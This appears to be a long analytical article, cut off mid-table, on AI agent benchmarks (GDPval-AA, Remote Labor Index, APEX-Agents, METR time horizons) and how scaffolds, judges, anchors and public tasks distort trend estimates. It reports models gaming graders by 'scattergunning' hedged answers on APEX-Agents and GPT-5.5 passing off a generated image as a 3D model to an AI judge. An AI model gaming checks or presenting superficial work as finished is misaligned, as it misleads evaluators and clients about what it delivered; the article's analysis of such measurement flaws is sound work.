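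Joining launch ratings across versions can also hide progress. Opus 5 was 114 points ahead of Fable 5 on version 2, and Opus 5.5 is 136 points ahead of Opus 5 on version 2.1. But Fable 5 launched at 1932 in June, Opus 5 launched at 1861 in July, and Opus 5.5 now has 1866, so plotting those ratings together makes progress appear to end in June.

Version 1 has the longest trend within a single version. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, led at launch with 1428, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and Fable 5 reached 1932 in June. That gain of about 85 points a month is the best estimate of pace that GDPval-AA offers, though ratings drifted on this version too. Opus 4.5 rose from 1399 at launch to 1452 in July. Chess-style Elo updates after every game, so the order of the games affects the result, and *Ranking Unraveled* lists inconsistent rankings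 among the problems of using it on language models. Artificial Analysis avoids the order problem by fitting all the comparisons together, but each new batch of opponents can still change the old ratings.

Some of that rise may also come from developers training their models on similar work, which any of them can do because the tasks have been public since September 2025. When Artificial Analysis revised its general index of model ability in September 2026, it gave private test sets more weight to prevent gaming. GDPval-AA had been the largest component of that index in June, at 20%, but Artificial Analysis dropped it in version 5.0.

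### What 1866 means

Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings. Adding the same number to every rating leaves every prediction unchanged, so the level depends entirely on the anchor, the original DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is pinned to 1600. DeepSeek released an updated V4.1 Flash in October, which has a separate leaderboard entry at 1746. If Artificial Analysis had pinned the updated version to 1600 instead, Opus 5.5 would be rated 1720 with no change in its ability. Benchmarks that check work against a fixed list of criteria, such as APEX-Agents-AA, don't have this problem. A win in GDPval-AA shows only that a judge preferred one deliverable to the other, and a client might have rejected both.

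Version 2 seemed to offer a fixed point by setting human work at 1000. GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 would then mean that it beats professionals more than 95% of the time. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 was lower, at 84.9%, even though it counts every tie as a win and Elo counts a tie as half a win. Different scaffolds and judges could explain some of the disagreement. The way the ratings are linked could also contribute. If most comparisons are between models with similar ratings, a top model is rarely compared directly with human work, and its distance from 1000 is the sum of many smaller gaps, each with its own error. Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, criticised the human rating as unclear and also criticised the use of AI judges and public questions.

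The two series also show different rates of improvement. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's win-or-tie rate rose by the equivalent of about 145 Elo points. On version 1 of GDPval-AA, the gain was about 350 points, using GPT-5.5's April score of 1777 from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. Human graders who often disagree pull win rates towards 50%, which makes real differences look smaller, while a single AI judge with consistent preferences may make them look larger. Whatever the cause, a slope in Elo points can't be converted into the rate at which models are catching up with professionals. Version 2.1 removes even the rough link to human work that existed in June, because its scale is tied to a DeepSeek model and human work isn't fixed at 1000.

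## Remote Labor Index: from 2.5% to 41% of freelance projects

Unlike GDPval-AA, the Remote Labor Index still compares agents with human professionals. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and people judge whether a client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's work. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped build the index, announced that the score was doubling every three months.

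That is correct as an average from launch to November. But the first score represents only six successful projects, the test became much easier partway through, and one model release accounts for about half of the rise.

### How a project passes

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the index. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After filtering these and adding a few from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. Each consists of a brief, the client's files and the work the professional delivered. One project is to make a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise. Others involve making floor plans, animated advertisements, browser games or sound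 effects. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with means of 28.9 hours and $633.

The agent gets the brief and the files and can't ask questions. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and grade it by majority vote as work a reasonable client would reject, as acceptable and as good as the freelancer's, or as better than the freelancer's. A small flaw is allowed if the freelancer's version has a similar one. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the two higher grades.

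Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators know which version a human made, and their training covers common faults in AI work. They had 20 minutes per project but took 11.4 on average because many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, so high agreement would be expected by chance. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94).

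The team's own checks are better evidence. The team reviewed every pass and removed the mistaken ones. Two members also regraded a deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found no good work that the evaluators had rejected. With a sample of 50, though, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 5.8%. At that rate, the evaluators would have wrongly rejected about 14 of the 234 projects that the best agent failed, more than twice the number it passed.

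### The scores as projects

Here are the models that set a record when they were released, with scores converted to projects and 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which works well when successes are rare:

| Model | Release | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | (index launched October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.75% | 9 | 2–7% |
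| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 | 2–8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 6.25% | 15 | 4–10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by early June 2026 | 8.33% | 20 | 5–13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 17.9% | 43 | 14–23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | 17–27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

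The scores up to Fable 5 come from the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. The last three scores come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Most of the 2026 release dates come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, the announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and, for Fable 5.1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

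The differences between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are the only ones between neighbouring rows that are too large to attribute to chance. The other neighbouring rows differ by one to eight projects. Every model attempts the same projects, so a project-by-project comparison could detect smaller differences than these intervals can, but the leaderboard doesn't include results for individual projects.

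The scores seem to include ten public projects that developers could train on. Mazeika and colleagues published these ten as examples and set aside 230 private projects for scoring, but the scores are multiples of 1/240. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2.08%, for example, is 5 out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives that figure. The ten public projects can add at most 4.2 percentage points, which was more than the record score in 2025 but matters little at 41%.

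Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. That was an interim result on 218 of the 240 projects, which works out at 35 passes. The later figure of 15.8% implies that Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22. The interim test was probably incomplete because Anthropic had suspended access to the model, which it later restored, according to update notices on its launch page, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

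### Newer models that scored lower

A later release date does not guarantee a higher score. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, passed three projects, or 1.25%. Four older agents, Manus, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, each passed between four and six. A gap of at most three projects is too small to establish that Gemini 3 Pro was worse, but the top of its 95% interval is 3.6%, so it was not a large improvement either.

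With so few passes, the ranking also depends on the measure. Mazeika and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from direct comparisons between agents to detect progress among deliverables that all fail. Human work is fixed at 1000, and Manus has the highest agent rating, at 509. ChatGPT agent is fifth by automation rate but third by Elo. Elo also puts Manus closer to human work, since a rating of 509 implies that it would match or beat the freelancer about 5.6% of the time, over twice its measured automation rate.

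The scores below first place were still close on 10 November 2026. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, Opus 5.5 was second on that day's leaderboard with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Gemini 4 Argon (17.1%). Opus 5.5 was ten projects ahead of fifth place and 48 behind first.

### Doubling every three months

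The increase from 6 projects to 99 is a factor of 16.5, or 4.04 doublings. The index launched a little over 12 months before the release of Fable 5.2, so the average doubling time is 3.1 months, the same figure the Center for AI Safety announced.

The October 2025 starting date is questionable because the paper appeared then, but Manus had produced the vast majority of its deliverables in June. Counting from June gives a doubling time of 4.2 months.

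The doubling time depends just as much on the first score, 2.5%, which has a 95% interval of 1.2% to 5.4%. Even if the November score is exact, the doubling time would be 2.4 months with a first score of 1.2% and 4.2 months with a first score of 5.4%.

Splitting the year at four record-setting releases shows how uneven the growth was:

| Period | Projects | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 6 to 10 | about 5 months |
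| February to 9 June 2026 | 10 to 38 | about 2 months |
| 9 June to 22 September 2026 | 38 to 51 | about 8 months |
| 22 September to 9 November 2026 | 51 to 99 | under 2 months |

No period had a doubling time close to three months. In late September, a forecaster using only the summer's releases would have expected a model to double Opus 5.5's score by the following May, but one did so in seven weeks. If the score doubled every three months, it would pass 100% in early March 2027.

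### A more generous test

Between February and June the record nearly quadrupled, but the Center for AI Safety also changed how it ran the agents. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which presents the July 2026 results for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, describes the new conditions:

| | Launch, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenHands, Scale AI's own computer-use scaffold, or the product's built-in one | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with a computer-use tool added |
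| Software | Command line or basic desktop, with image, speech and video generators | Full Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications |
| Time limit | One hour by default in the computer-use scaffold | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review | None by a second agent | A critic agent sends work back |

The new setup also has a powerful graphics processor for projects that need one, and it runs each model at a high effort setting. Little of this appears on the leaderboard, where Scale Labs still lists the $30 limit above a table that includes scores from the $50 and $150 runs.

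Earlier agents could also control a mouse and screen, but at first this didn't obviously help. GPT-5 passed two projects with Scale AI's computer-use scaffold and four with the command line alone. The leaderboard lists each agent's best result, so it shows four for GPT-5. The July agents had far more software to use, including Blender for 3D models, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music.

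The critic may have made a bigger difference. At launch the average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce and none reached the $30 limit, because agents stopped once they judged the job finished, so a higher limit alone would have changed nothing. In the July setup, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the first agent keeps revising until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results and that extra spending led to better work, but it gives no figure for the effect.

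The effect may well have been substantial. In a sample of about 400 evaluations from the launch runs, 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. A reviewer would catch many of these faults just by opening the files. Poor quality, found in 46% of deliverables, is harder to fix by sending work back.

Fable 5's larger budget also makes the July scores harder to compare. The Center for AI Safety allowed it $150 per project because its tokens cost more and a $50 limit would have cut off too many projects. But unless its tokens cost at least three times as much as Opus 4.8's, Fable 5 could use more of them on each project before reaching its limit.

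A dollar limit also allows more work when prices fall. Anthropic cut the price of Fable's output from $50 to $40 per million tokens with version 5.2, so the same budget buys 25% more output. With version 5.1, it had already made rereading previously processed material 75% cheaper, and long-running agents do this constantly. If the Center for AI Safety kept the $150 limit in November, Fable 5.2 could use more tokens than Fable 5 could in July.

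### What a rerun would settle

Running an older model under the July conditions would separate the effect of the new setup from that of better models. Opus 4.6 is the obvious candidate because it held the record before the change. Suppose, hypothetically, that it passed 20 projects instead of 10. The new setup would then account for a doubling, and better models for the remaining factor of 1.9. The doubling time from February to June due to better models alone would be over 4 months instead of 2, close to the pace before February.

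One rerun might not be enough, because a critic could help a strong model more than a weak one, which may not be able to fix the faults the critic finds. Running Fable 5 under the launch conditions would test whether the setup makes a bigger difference to it than to Opus 4.6. If it does, the setup's effect depends on the model and can't be given as a single number.

Neither the Center for AI Safety's July results nor the Scale Labs leaderboard includes a rerun of an older model. A rerun wouldn't be especially expensive. Running the model on 240 projects would cost at most $12,000 with a limit of $50 per project, and having three evaluators judge each project would take about 140 hours in total at the speed they worked in 2025.

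The best available estimate of the models' own progress comes from comparing agents that ran under similar conditions. The score rose from 38 projects with Fable 5 in June to 99 with Fable 5.2 in November, a doubling time of 3.6 months. Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents on the November leaderboard had up to 24 hours and a budget for each project, as in July. If nothing else important changed, the index was still rising quickly after the setup stopped improving. But this estimate is based on only two models, both from the same company.

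### The November jump

Anthropic does not say on its product page who ran or graded the November tests. The index's own leaderboard had the same scores a day after Fable 5.2 came out, and Scale Labs does the index's manual grading, so its evaluators probably judged this work too. It is less clear who ran the agents. GPT-6 Astra's score is also on both the product page and the leaderboard, so the comparison with OpenAI doesn't seem to come from a private Anthropic test.

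A higher effort setting doesn't explain the jump. Anthropic labels Fable 5.2's score "High effort" and states that unlabeled scores come from each model's highest available setting. The older Claude models therefore appear to have run at their maximum setting, while Fable 5.2 did not.

Scores on other benchmarks changed much less between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The newer model, Fable 5.2, scores slightly lower on GDPval-AA. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz singles out the gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important, but also lists many scores that barely changed. Scores rose from 80% to 83% on OfficeQA, a test of office work, and from 6.4% to 7.2% on a benchmark of legal work.

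One of the larger gains in his list was on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, where the score without tools rose from 49% to 75%. Anthropic also promotes the model for 3D design, hardware, animation and video with sound. The Remote Labor Index has an unusually large share of such work, including 3D modelling, architecture, video and product design. So a likely explanation for the jump is that Fable 5.2 improved most at visual and spatial tasks, which make up much of this benchmark but little of most others. Scores by category would show whether that's right. If it is, the jump is real but is weaker evidence of the pace of progress in fields such as accounting.

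### An AI judge would have made the trend steeper

Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built a judge from a leading AI agent, which opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned a single threshold so that the judge's overall pass rate on four older systems (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max) roughly matched the 3.3% that human evaluators had given them. Then they applied the judge, unchanged, to two newer models:

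| | Human evaluators | AI judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The judge's ranking of the models was close to the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order), though a high correlation is easier to achieve with so few models. Other reasonable thresholds produced similar overestimates.

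The threshold was calibrated to give the right answer at the left end of the trend line, so all the error appeared at the right end. From the older systems to Opus 4.8, the human scores rise by 5 points and the judge's by more than 15, which makes the judge's slope over three times as steep. The human scores double 1.3 times and the judge's about 2.6 times, so the doubling time calculated from the judge's scores is half as long. Checking only whether the judge ranked the models correctly would not reveal this error.

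The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's weak computer skills. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and had no surface textures, but to catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look at its geometry. A judge that makes only superficial checks was about right on older agents, because their failures tended to be visible at a glance, but it passes newer agents' work, which is polished but has deeper faults.

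The experiment is relevant to GDPval-AA, although the AI judges there do a different task. They choose the better of two deliverables, which may be easier than deciding whether one is good enough. The experiment's judge ranked the models well, which suggests that the order of models on AI-judged leaderboards is more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

Human evaluators could make the same mistake to a lesser degree. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and longer sessions. An evaluator with 20 minutes can easily tell that a video is far too short, but noticing that the rooms in a 3D house don't quite match the client's measurements takes longer. If the time per project stayed the same while the deliverables improved, some of the projects that recently passed may have faults that evaluators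 didn't have time to find.

### Long projects are not harder for agents

The freelancers reported how long each project took them, so the Center for AI Safety could test whether agents fail more often on longer projects. Agents do fail more often on longer tasks in software, and METR's time horizons depend on that pattern. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the pass rate for the models tested in July stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased.

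When the work is this varied, the time a project takes a person doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for an AI. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person, but current agents can't do either reliably. Digital art and coding may take a person hours and an agent minutes. Even Fable 5 had only 38 passes across projects of all lengths, so a modest decline in pass rate on longer projects could have gone unnoticed, but a decline as steep as the one in software would probably have been visible.

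As a result, the automation rate can't be converted into the length of job that agents can handle. It also doesn't measure the share of freelance earnings at stake. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those six projects were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

The 41.3% is also not an estimate for freelance work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, which probably makes the score too high. It is also too low in one respect, because they excluded content writing, where AI could already do many of the projects. Excluding work that AI could already do in 2025 also helped the series start near zero, where it had the most room to double.

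## APEX-Agents: banking, consulting and legal work

APEX-Agents covers the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, whereas the Remote Labor Index has more design and media work. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers, published APEX-Agents in January 2026. At the time, the best model solved 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt. By late November the top score was 84.2%.

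Those two scores come from different versions of the test. In September Mercor halved the number of tasks, changed the instructions and replaced the judge. Almost a third of the apparent rise is the gap between the last record on the old version and the first top score on the new one.

### One task from prompt to score

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of professionals acted out client projects for 5 to 10 days. One person played the client, and the others took roles such as partner or analyst. They sent emails, did research and produced finished spreadsheets, reports and slides. The projects produced 33 simulated workplaces, which Mercor calls worlds, with an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each occupation. An agent has to solve each task using one world's files and applications, without web search.

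In one banking task, the agent must calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue (KVUE), a consumer health company, to two decimal places. It has to find the implied share price in the project's valuation model and the diluted earnings per share in the annual financials dated 23 December 2025, divide the first by the second, and reply with the result. With invented figures of $21.60 for the price and $0.54 for diluted earnings per share, the answer would be 40.00. An agent that used basic earnings of $0.55 per share instead would get 39.27 and fail.

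Each task has a rubric of one to ten true-or-false criteria, about four on average. In the original version, Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion separately, and an attempt passed only if it met all of them. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 test verdicts. Every agent tried every task eight times. Its score on a task is the percentage of those attempts that passed, and the headline score, Pass@1, is the average over all tasks.

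Most tasks are short compared with the Remote Labor Index's projects. Other experts did 96 of them from scratch and took an average of 1.37 hours per task. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require a written reply and no file.

The experts who wrote the tasks could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise the tasks in response, which probably lowered those models' scores. All three scored 18.3% or 18.4% at launch, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the experts did not use for this, scored 23.0% and 24.0%. Newer models can gain a few points on such a benchmark because nobody revised the tasks to make those models fail.

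### A series in two parts

These are the leading scores, plus two that fell short of a record (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2):

| Model | Release | Version | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | by January 2026 | original | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | by April 2026 | original | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | by early June 2026 | original | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | original | 43.5% |
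| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1.1 | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 1.1 | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | by October 2026 | 1.1 | 75.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by October 2026 | 1.1 | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 1.1 | 80.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | by late November 2026 | 1.1 | 84.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes from an aggregator page, LLM Stats' *APEX-Agents*. The next two scores come from Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* and *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. The version 1.1 scores come from Mercor's *APEX newsletter* and *APEX Benchmarks*. Several dates are the latest possible ones. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash is listed before Claude Opus 4.8 in the sequence of notes on Mercor's *Model releases*, so its date is no later than early June.

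In July Mercor called Opus 5 the new leader with 43.5%, although Gemini 3.5 Flash had already scored 49.6%. Mercor had probably excluded Gemini's score. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that early that month they discovered some models were raising their scores by "scattergunning", or giving several answers to a question that had only one. The original judge checked only whether the correct information was present, so in the Kenvue example an agent could reply "40.00 on diluted earnings, 39.27 on basic earnings" and pass. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this. It doesn't name them, but Opus 5 could not have led if Gemini's score still counted.

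Version 1.1 has 240 tasks in 31 worlds. Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times to ensure each had a single correct answer, and added missing details, such as which convention a firm uses, to the emails and documents in each task's world. Mercor now instructs agents to look there and not to hedge. A new judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash with a tuned prompt, gives hedged answers zero. Mercor also added most of the software packages that agents had tried to use when running code. Scores from before and after the September break are therefore based on different task sets, tools and grading.

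Bennett and colleagues report that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The APEX-Agents score rose by 25 points from Opus 5 in July to Fable 5.1 in September, but most of that gain probably came from the new version of the benchmark, because the two models score close together on other benchmarks. Fable 5.1's GDPval-AA rating is only 37 points above Opus 5's, which means it wins about 55% of comparisons between them. Mercor lists the two models at 63.6% and 63.7% on APEX-SWE, its software benchmark.

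Of the 60.2-point rise from 24.0% to 84.2%, 25.6 points came on the original version, where hedging may have inflated the last score, and 15.6 came on version 1.1. The other 19.0 are the gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on the old test and Fable 5.1's on the new one, and nobody can divide them cleanly between better models and an easier test. A line through all the scores rises about 6 points a month. A line through the version 1.1 scores alone rises between 5 and 6, so the change of version happens not to distort the average slope much, but the version 1.1 scores cover less than three months of releases.

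The highest achievable score is also unclear. The new judge wrongly fails 8.0% of criteria that should pass, compared with 5.3% for the simpler judge Bennett and colleagues tested it against. If those errors were independent, a flawless answer to a task with four criteria would pass only 72% of the time (0.92⁴). Several models score above that, so the errors must cluster, perhaps in answers that resemble hedging.

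### Small gaps and cheaper models

Scores on version 1.1 have margins of error of 4 to 5 points. If two models' errors are independent, their scores need to differ by about 6 or 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Gemini 4 Argon's 6.9-point lead over Sonnet 5.5 is just large enough. Sonnet 5.5's 2.0-point lead over Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.5's 4.9-point lead over Fable 5.1 are too small. In November the top three, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2, were within 4.1 points of one another. A task-by-task comparison, like the one Vidgen and colleagues made for the launch scores, could detect smaller differences.

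Some cheaper models match or beat more expensive ones. At launch, Gemini 3 Flash scored 5.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, Google's more expensive model, and the difference was significant in the task-by-task comparison. Flash used about 5.3 million tokens per attempt, eight times as many as Pro. In the autumn, Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, scored 2.0 points higher than Opus 5.5, too small a difference to establish that it is better. Mercor also reported a score of 67.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, almost the same as Fable 5.1's.

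One reason may be that version 1.1 rewards searching messages for missing details. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93.1% of runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its results improved more than any other model's. An otherwise excellent model can lose many points by not opening the mail application, and training it to open the application would probably be fairly easy.

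The ranking would also change if Mercor counted only the tasks that a model solves every time. In September GPT-6 Astra had the best result on that measure, solving 56.3% of tasks in all four attempts, although Fable 5.1 led on single attempts. The stricter measure is more useful for a bank that can't check every number. When the benchmark launched, the best model solved 13.4% of tasks in all eight of its attempts, but that figure isn't directly comparable because succeeding eight times is harder than succeeding four times and the tasks have changed.

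### Two runs of one benchmark

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, APEX-Agents-AA, with a setup that resembles Mercor's original. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026), it described this version as newly hosted. The settings for version 1.1 come from Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* and its data set page, *APEX-Agents 1.1*.

| | Mercor, original | Artificial Analysis | Mercor, version 1.1 |
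|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 452 of the original 480 | 240 |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Step limit | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| Scaffold | Mercor's | Stirrup | Mercor's, revised |
| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | tuned DeepSeek V4 Flash |

Artificial Analysis left out two banking worlds that depend on outside services. It kept Mercor's simulated workplaces and the way agents pick their tools, but it truncated long tool outputs.

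Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% in Mercor's original test and 47.1% in Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, which used a different scaffold and a lower step limit. The 2.5-point gap could easily be chance, and who ran the test made little difference for this model. The two tests may not agree as closely for other models, because the effect of a scaffold varies between models.

Since Gemini 3.5 Flash, the top score has risen almost three times as much in Mercor's run as in Artificial Analysis's. In the spring, The Aggregate Digest listed Claude Opus 4.6 in third place on Artificial Analysis's version, with 33.0%. By November, Qwen4 Max led that version with 59.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 47.1% and Qwen3.8 Max with 42.4%. The top score there had risen by 12.0 points since Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 34.6 points in Mercor's run.

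Mercor's revision explains part of that difference. Much of the rest is probably because Artificial Analysis hasn't tested some of the leading models, as its top three include no Gemini 4 or Claude model. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on Mercor's version and would have had to score below 42.4% on Artificial Analysis's to miss third place, so it's more likely that Artificial Analysis hasn't tested it.

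Artificial Analysis's series has the advantage of tasks and a judge that have stayed close to the originals, but it may also have kept the original flaw. Artificial Analysis describes no penalty for hedged answers, so some of Qwen4 Max's lead could come from giving more than one answer. Mercor fixed that problem, but its scores from before and after the fix no longer form a single trend line.

### Public tasks and training data for sale

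In January Mercor released the entire benchmark, as Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents*, announced, including the rubrics and the experts' model answers. All 240 tasks of version 1.1 are available in the same way to anyone who accepts Mercor's conditions, which forbid using them for training. Whether a private set also exists is confusing, because Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes the whole data set as open and later states that the full task set stays private. The leaderboard uses 240 tasks, the same number as the public release, so there is probably no private set behind the scores. (The page seems out of date in other ways. Its scores by occupation for Fable 5.1 can't average more than 62.5%, against 68.6% overall.)

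A developer can prepare for the test without breaking the conditions. Mercor sells more than 50,000 expert-written tasks in over 30 fields and advertises them as "ready to train on today". It also offers custom evaluations and training data for agents.

Mercor's own experiments show that training on such data raises scores. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes training GLM 4.6, an open model, on 874 tasks from 50 worlds, none of which appear in the benchmark. The model's APEX-Agents score nearly doubled from 3.8%, and its score on the legal tasks tripled. Improvement was close to linear throughout training, so more data would probably have helped further. In June Mercor (2026) reported a larger gain, from 5% to 25%, after another company trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. No model had scored as high as 25% in January. Mercor described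 this as training "on APEX-Agents", so it is unclear whether the model practised on the benchmark's own tasks.

But both models started very low, and weak agents often have faults that training can fix quickly. At launch, the open model Kimi K2 Thinking ran out of steps in 29.8% of its attempts, often because it was stuck in a loop. Models that already solve most tasks have fewer such faults left to fix, so we can't tell from these experiments how many of Gemini 4 Carbon's points came from similar training.

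This kind of training can also teach an agent skills that a law firm would want. In one legal task, the original GLM 4.6 assumed that a company's payments to shareholders were correct. The trained version read the relevant tax rules, checked the payments with a few short programs and found that one shareholder had received too much. Foody and colleagues report results only for APEX-Agents, so their results don't show whether the skill carries over to work that doesn't resemble Mercor's tasks, which is what matters for the trend.

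A score near zero on Harvey LAB, another legal benchmark, is not a sign of overtraining on APEX-Agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had led APEX-Agents with 49.6%, scored 0.7% on Mercor's *Harvey LAB* leaderboard. But Harvey LAB's rubrics are much longer, with a median of 55 criteria per task in the private set that Artificial Analysis uses. If the criteria are independent, an agent that passes half of all four-criterion tasks meets each criterion about 84% of the time, and its chance of meeting all 55 is less than 1 in 10,000.

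The order of the models is more suspicious, because it differs between APEX-Agents and Harvey LAB. Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 came second on APEX-Agents, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Harvey LAB, Opus 4.8 scored 9.4%, about 13 times Gemini's score. Some of Gemini's lead therefore seems to have been specific to APEX-Agents, whether because of training or hedging.

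In the autumn results, Gemini 4 Argon leads Harvey LAB with 27.4%, so Google's models have also improved greatly on legal work outside APEX-Agents. This is the best evidence that APEX-Agents scores haven't risen only because developers prepared for that test, although they can prepare for Harvey LAB as well.

A cleaner check would use new tasks of the same kind. Mercor has written some for ten other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.9% on that benchmark's public tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 77.8%, but both scored 78.7% on Mercor's new ones. If the new tasks were simply harder, both scores should have fallen. With only 50 new tasks, each score is uncertain by about 11 points, and Mercor shows only the five models that did best on them, which favours models that got lucky. Even so, an 18-point lead would seldom disappear by chance, and familiarity with the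 public tasks is a plausible explanation.

On GDPval, all five models listed scored 9.5 to 17.9 points lower on the new tasks. Developers may have trained on the public tasks, or Mercor may have written harder ones. New tasks can also be easier, as they were for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions on which GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 44.9% to 70.7%.

APEX-Agents is not among the ten. To check its trend, Mercor could build several new worlds, keep them private, and test a spring model and an autumn model on both the new and the public tasks under identical conditions. If the autumn model's lead were much smaller in the new worlds, exposure to the public tasks would be a likely cause. An equally large lead would make that explanation unlikely, but the lead could still come from training on similar tasks that the model's developer had bought.

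## METR's time horizons: doubling times in software work

METR expresses an agent's ability as a length of time, which avoids the ceiling on percentage scores that the best models are approaching on APEX-Agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The longest horizon METR had measured rose from about an hour in early 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026.

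METR has published doubling times of about seven months, 89 days and 3.6 months for time horizons. All describe fast exponential growth, but they cover different periods and sets of tasks. Changing only the tasks has shortened the doubling time by a fifth, and choosing a different model as the last data point can more than double it.

### From human hours to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These are some of them:

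| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
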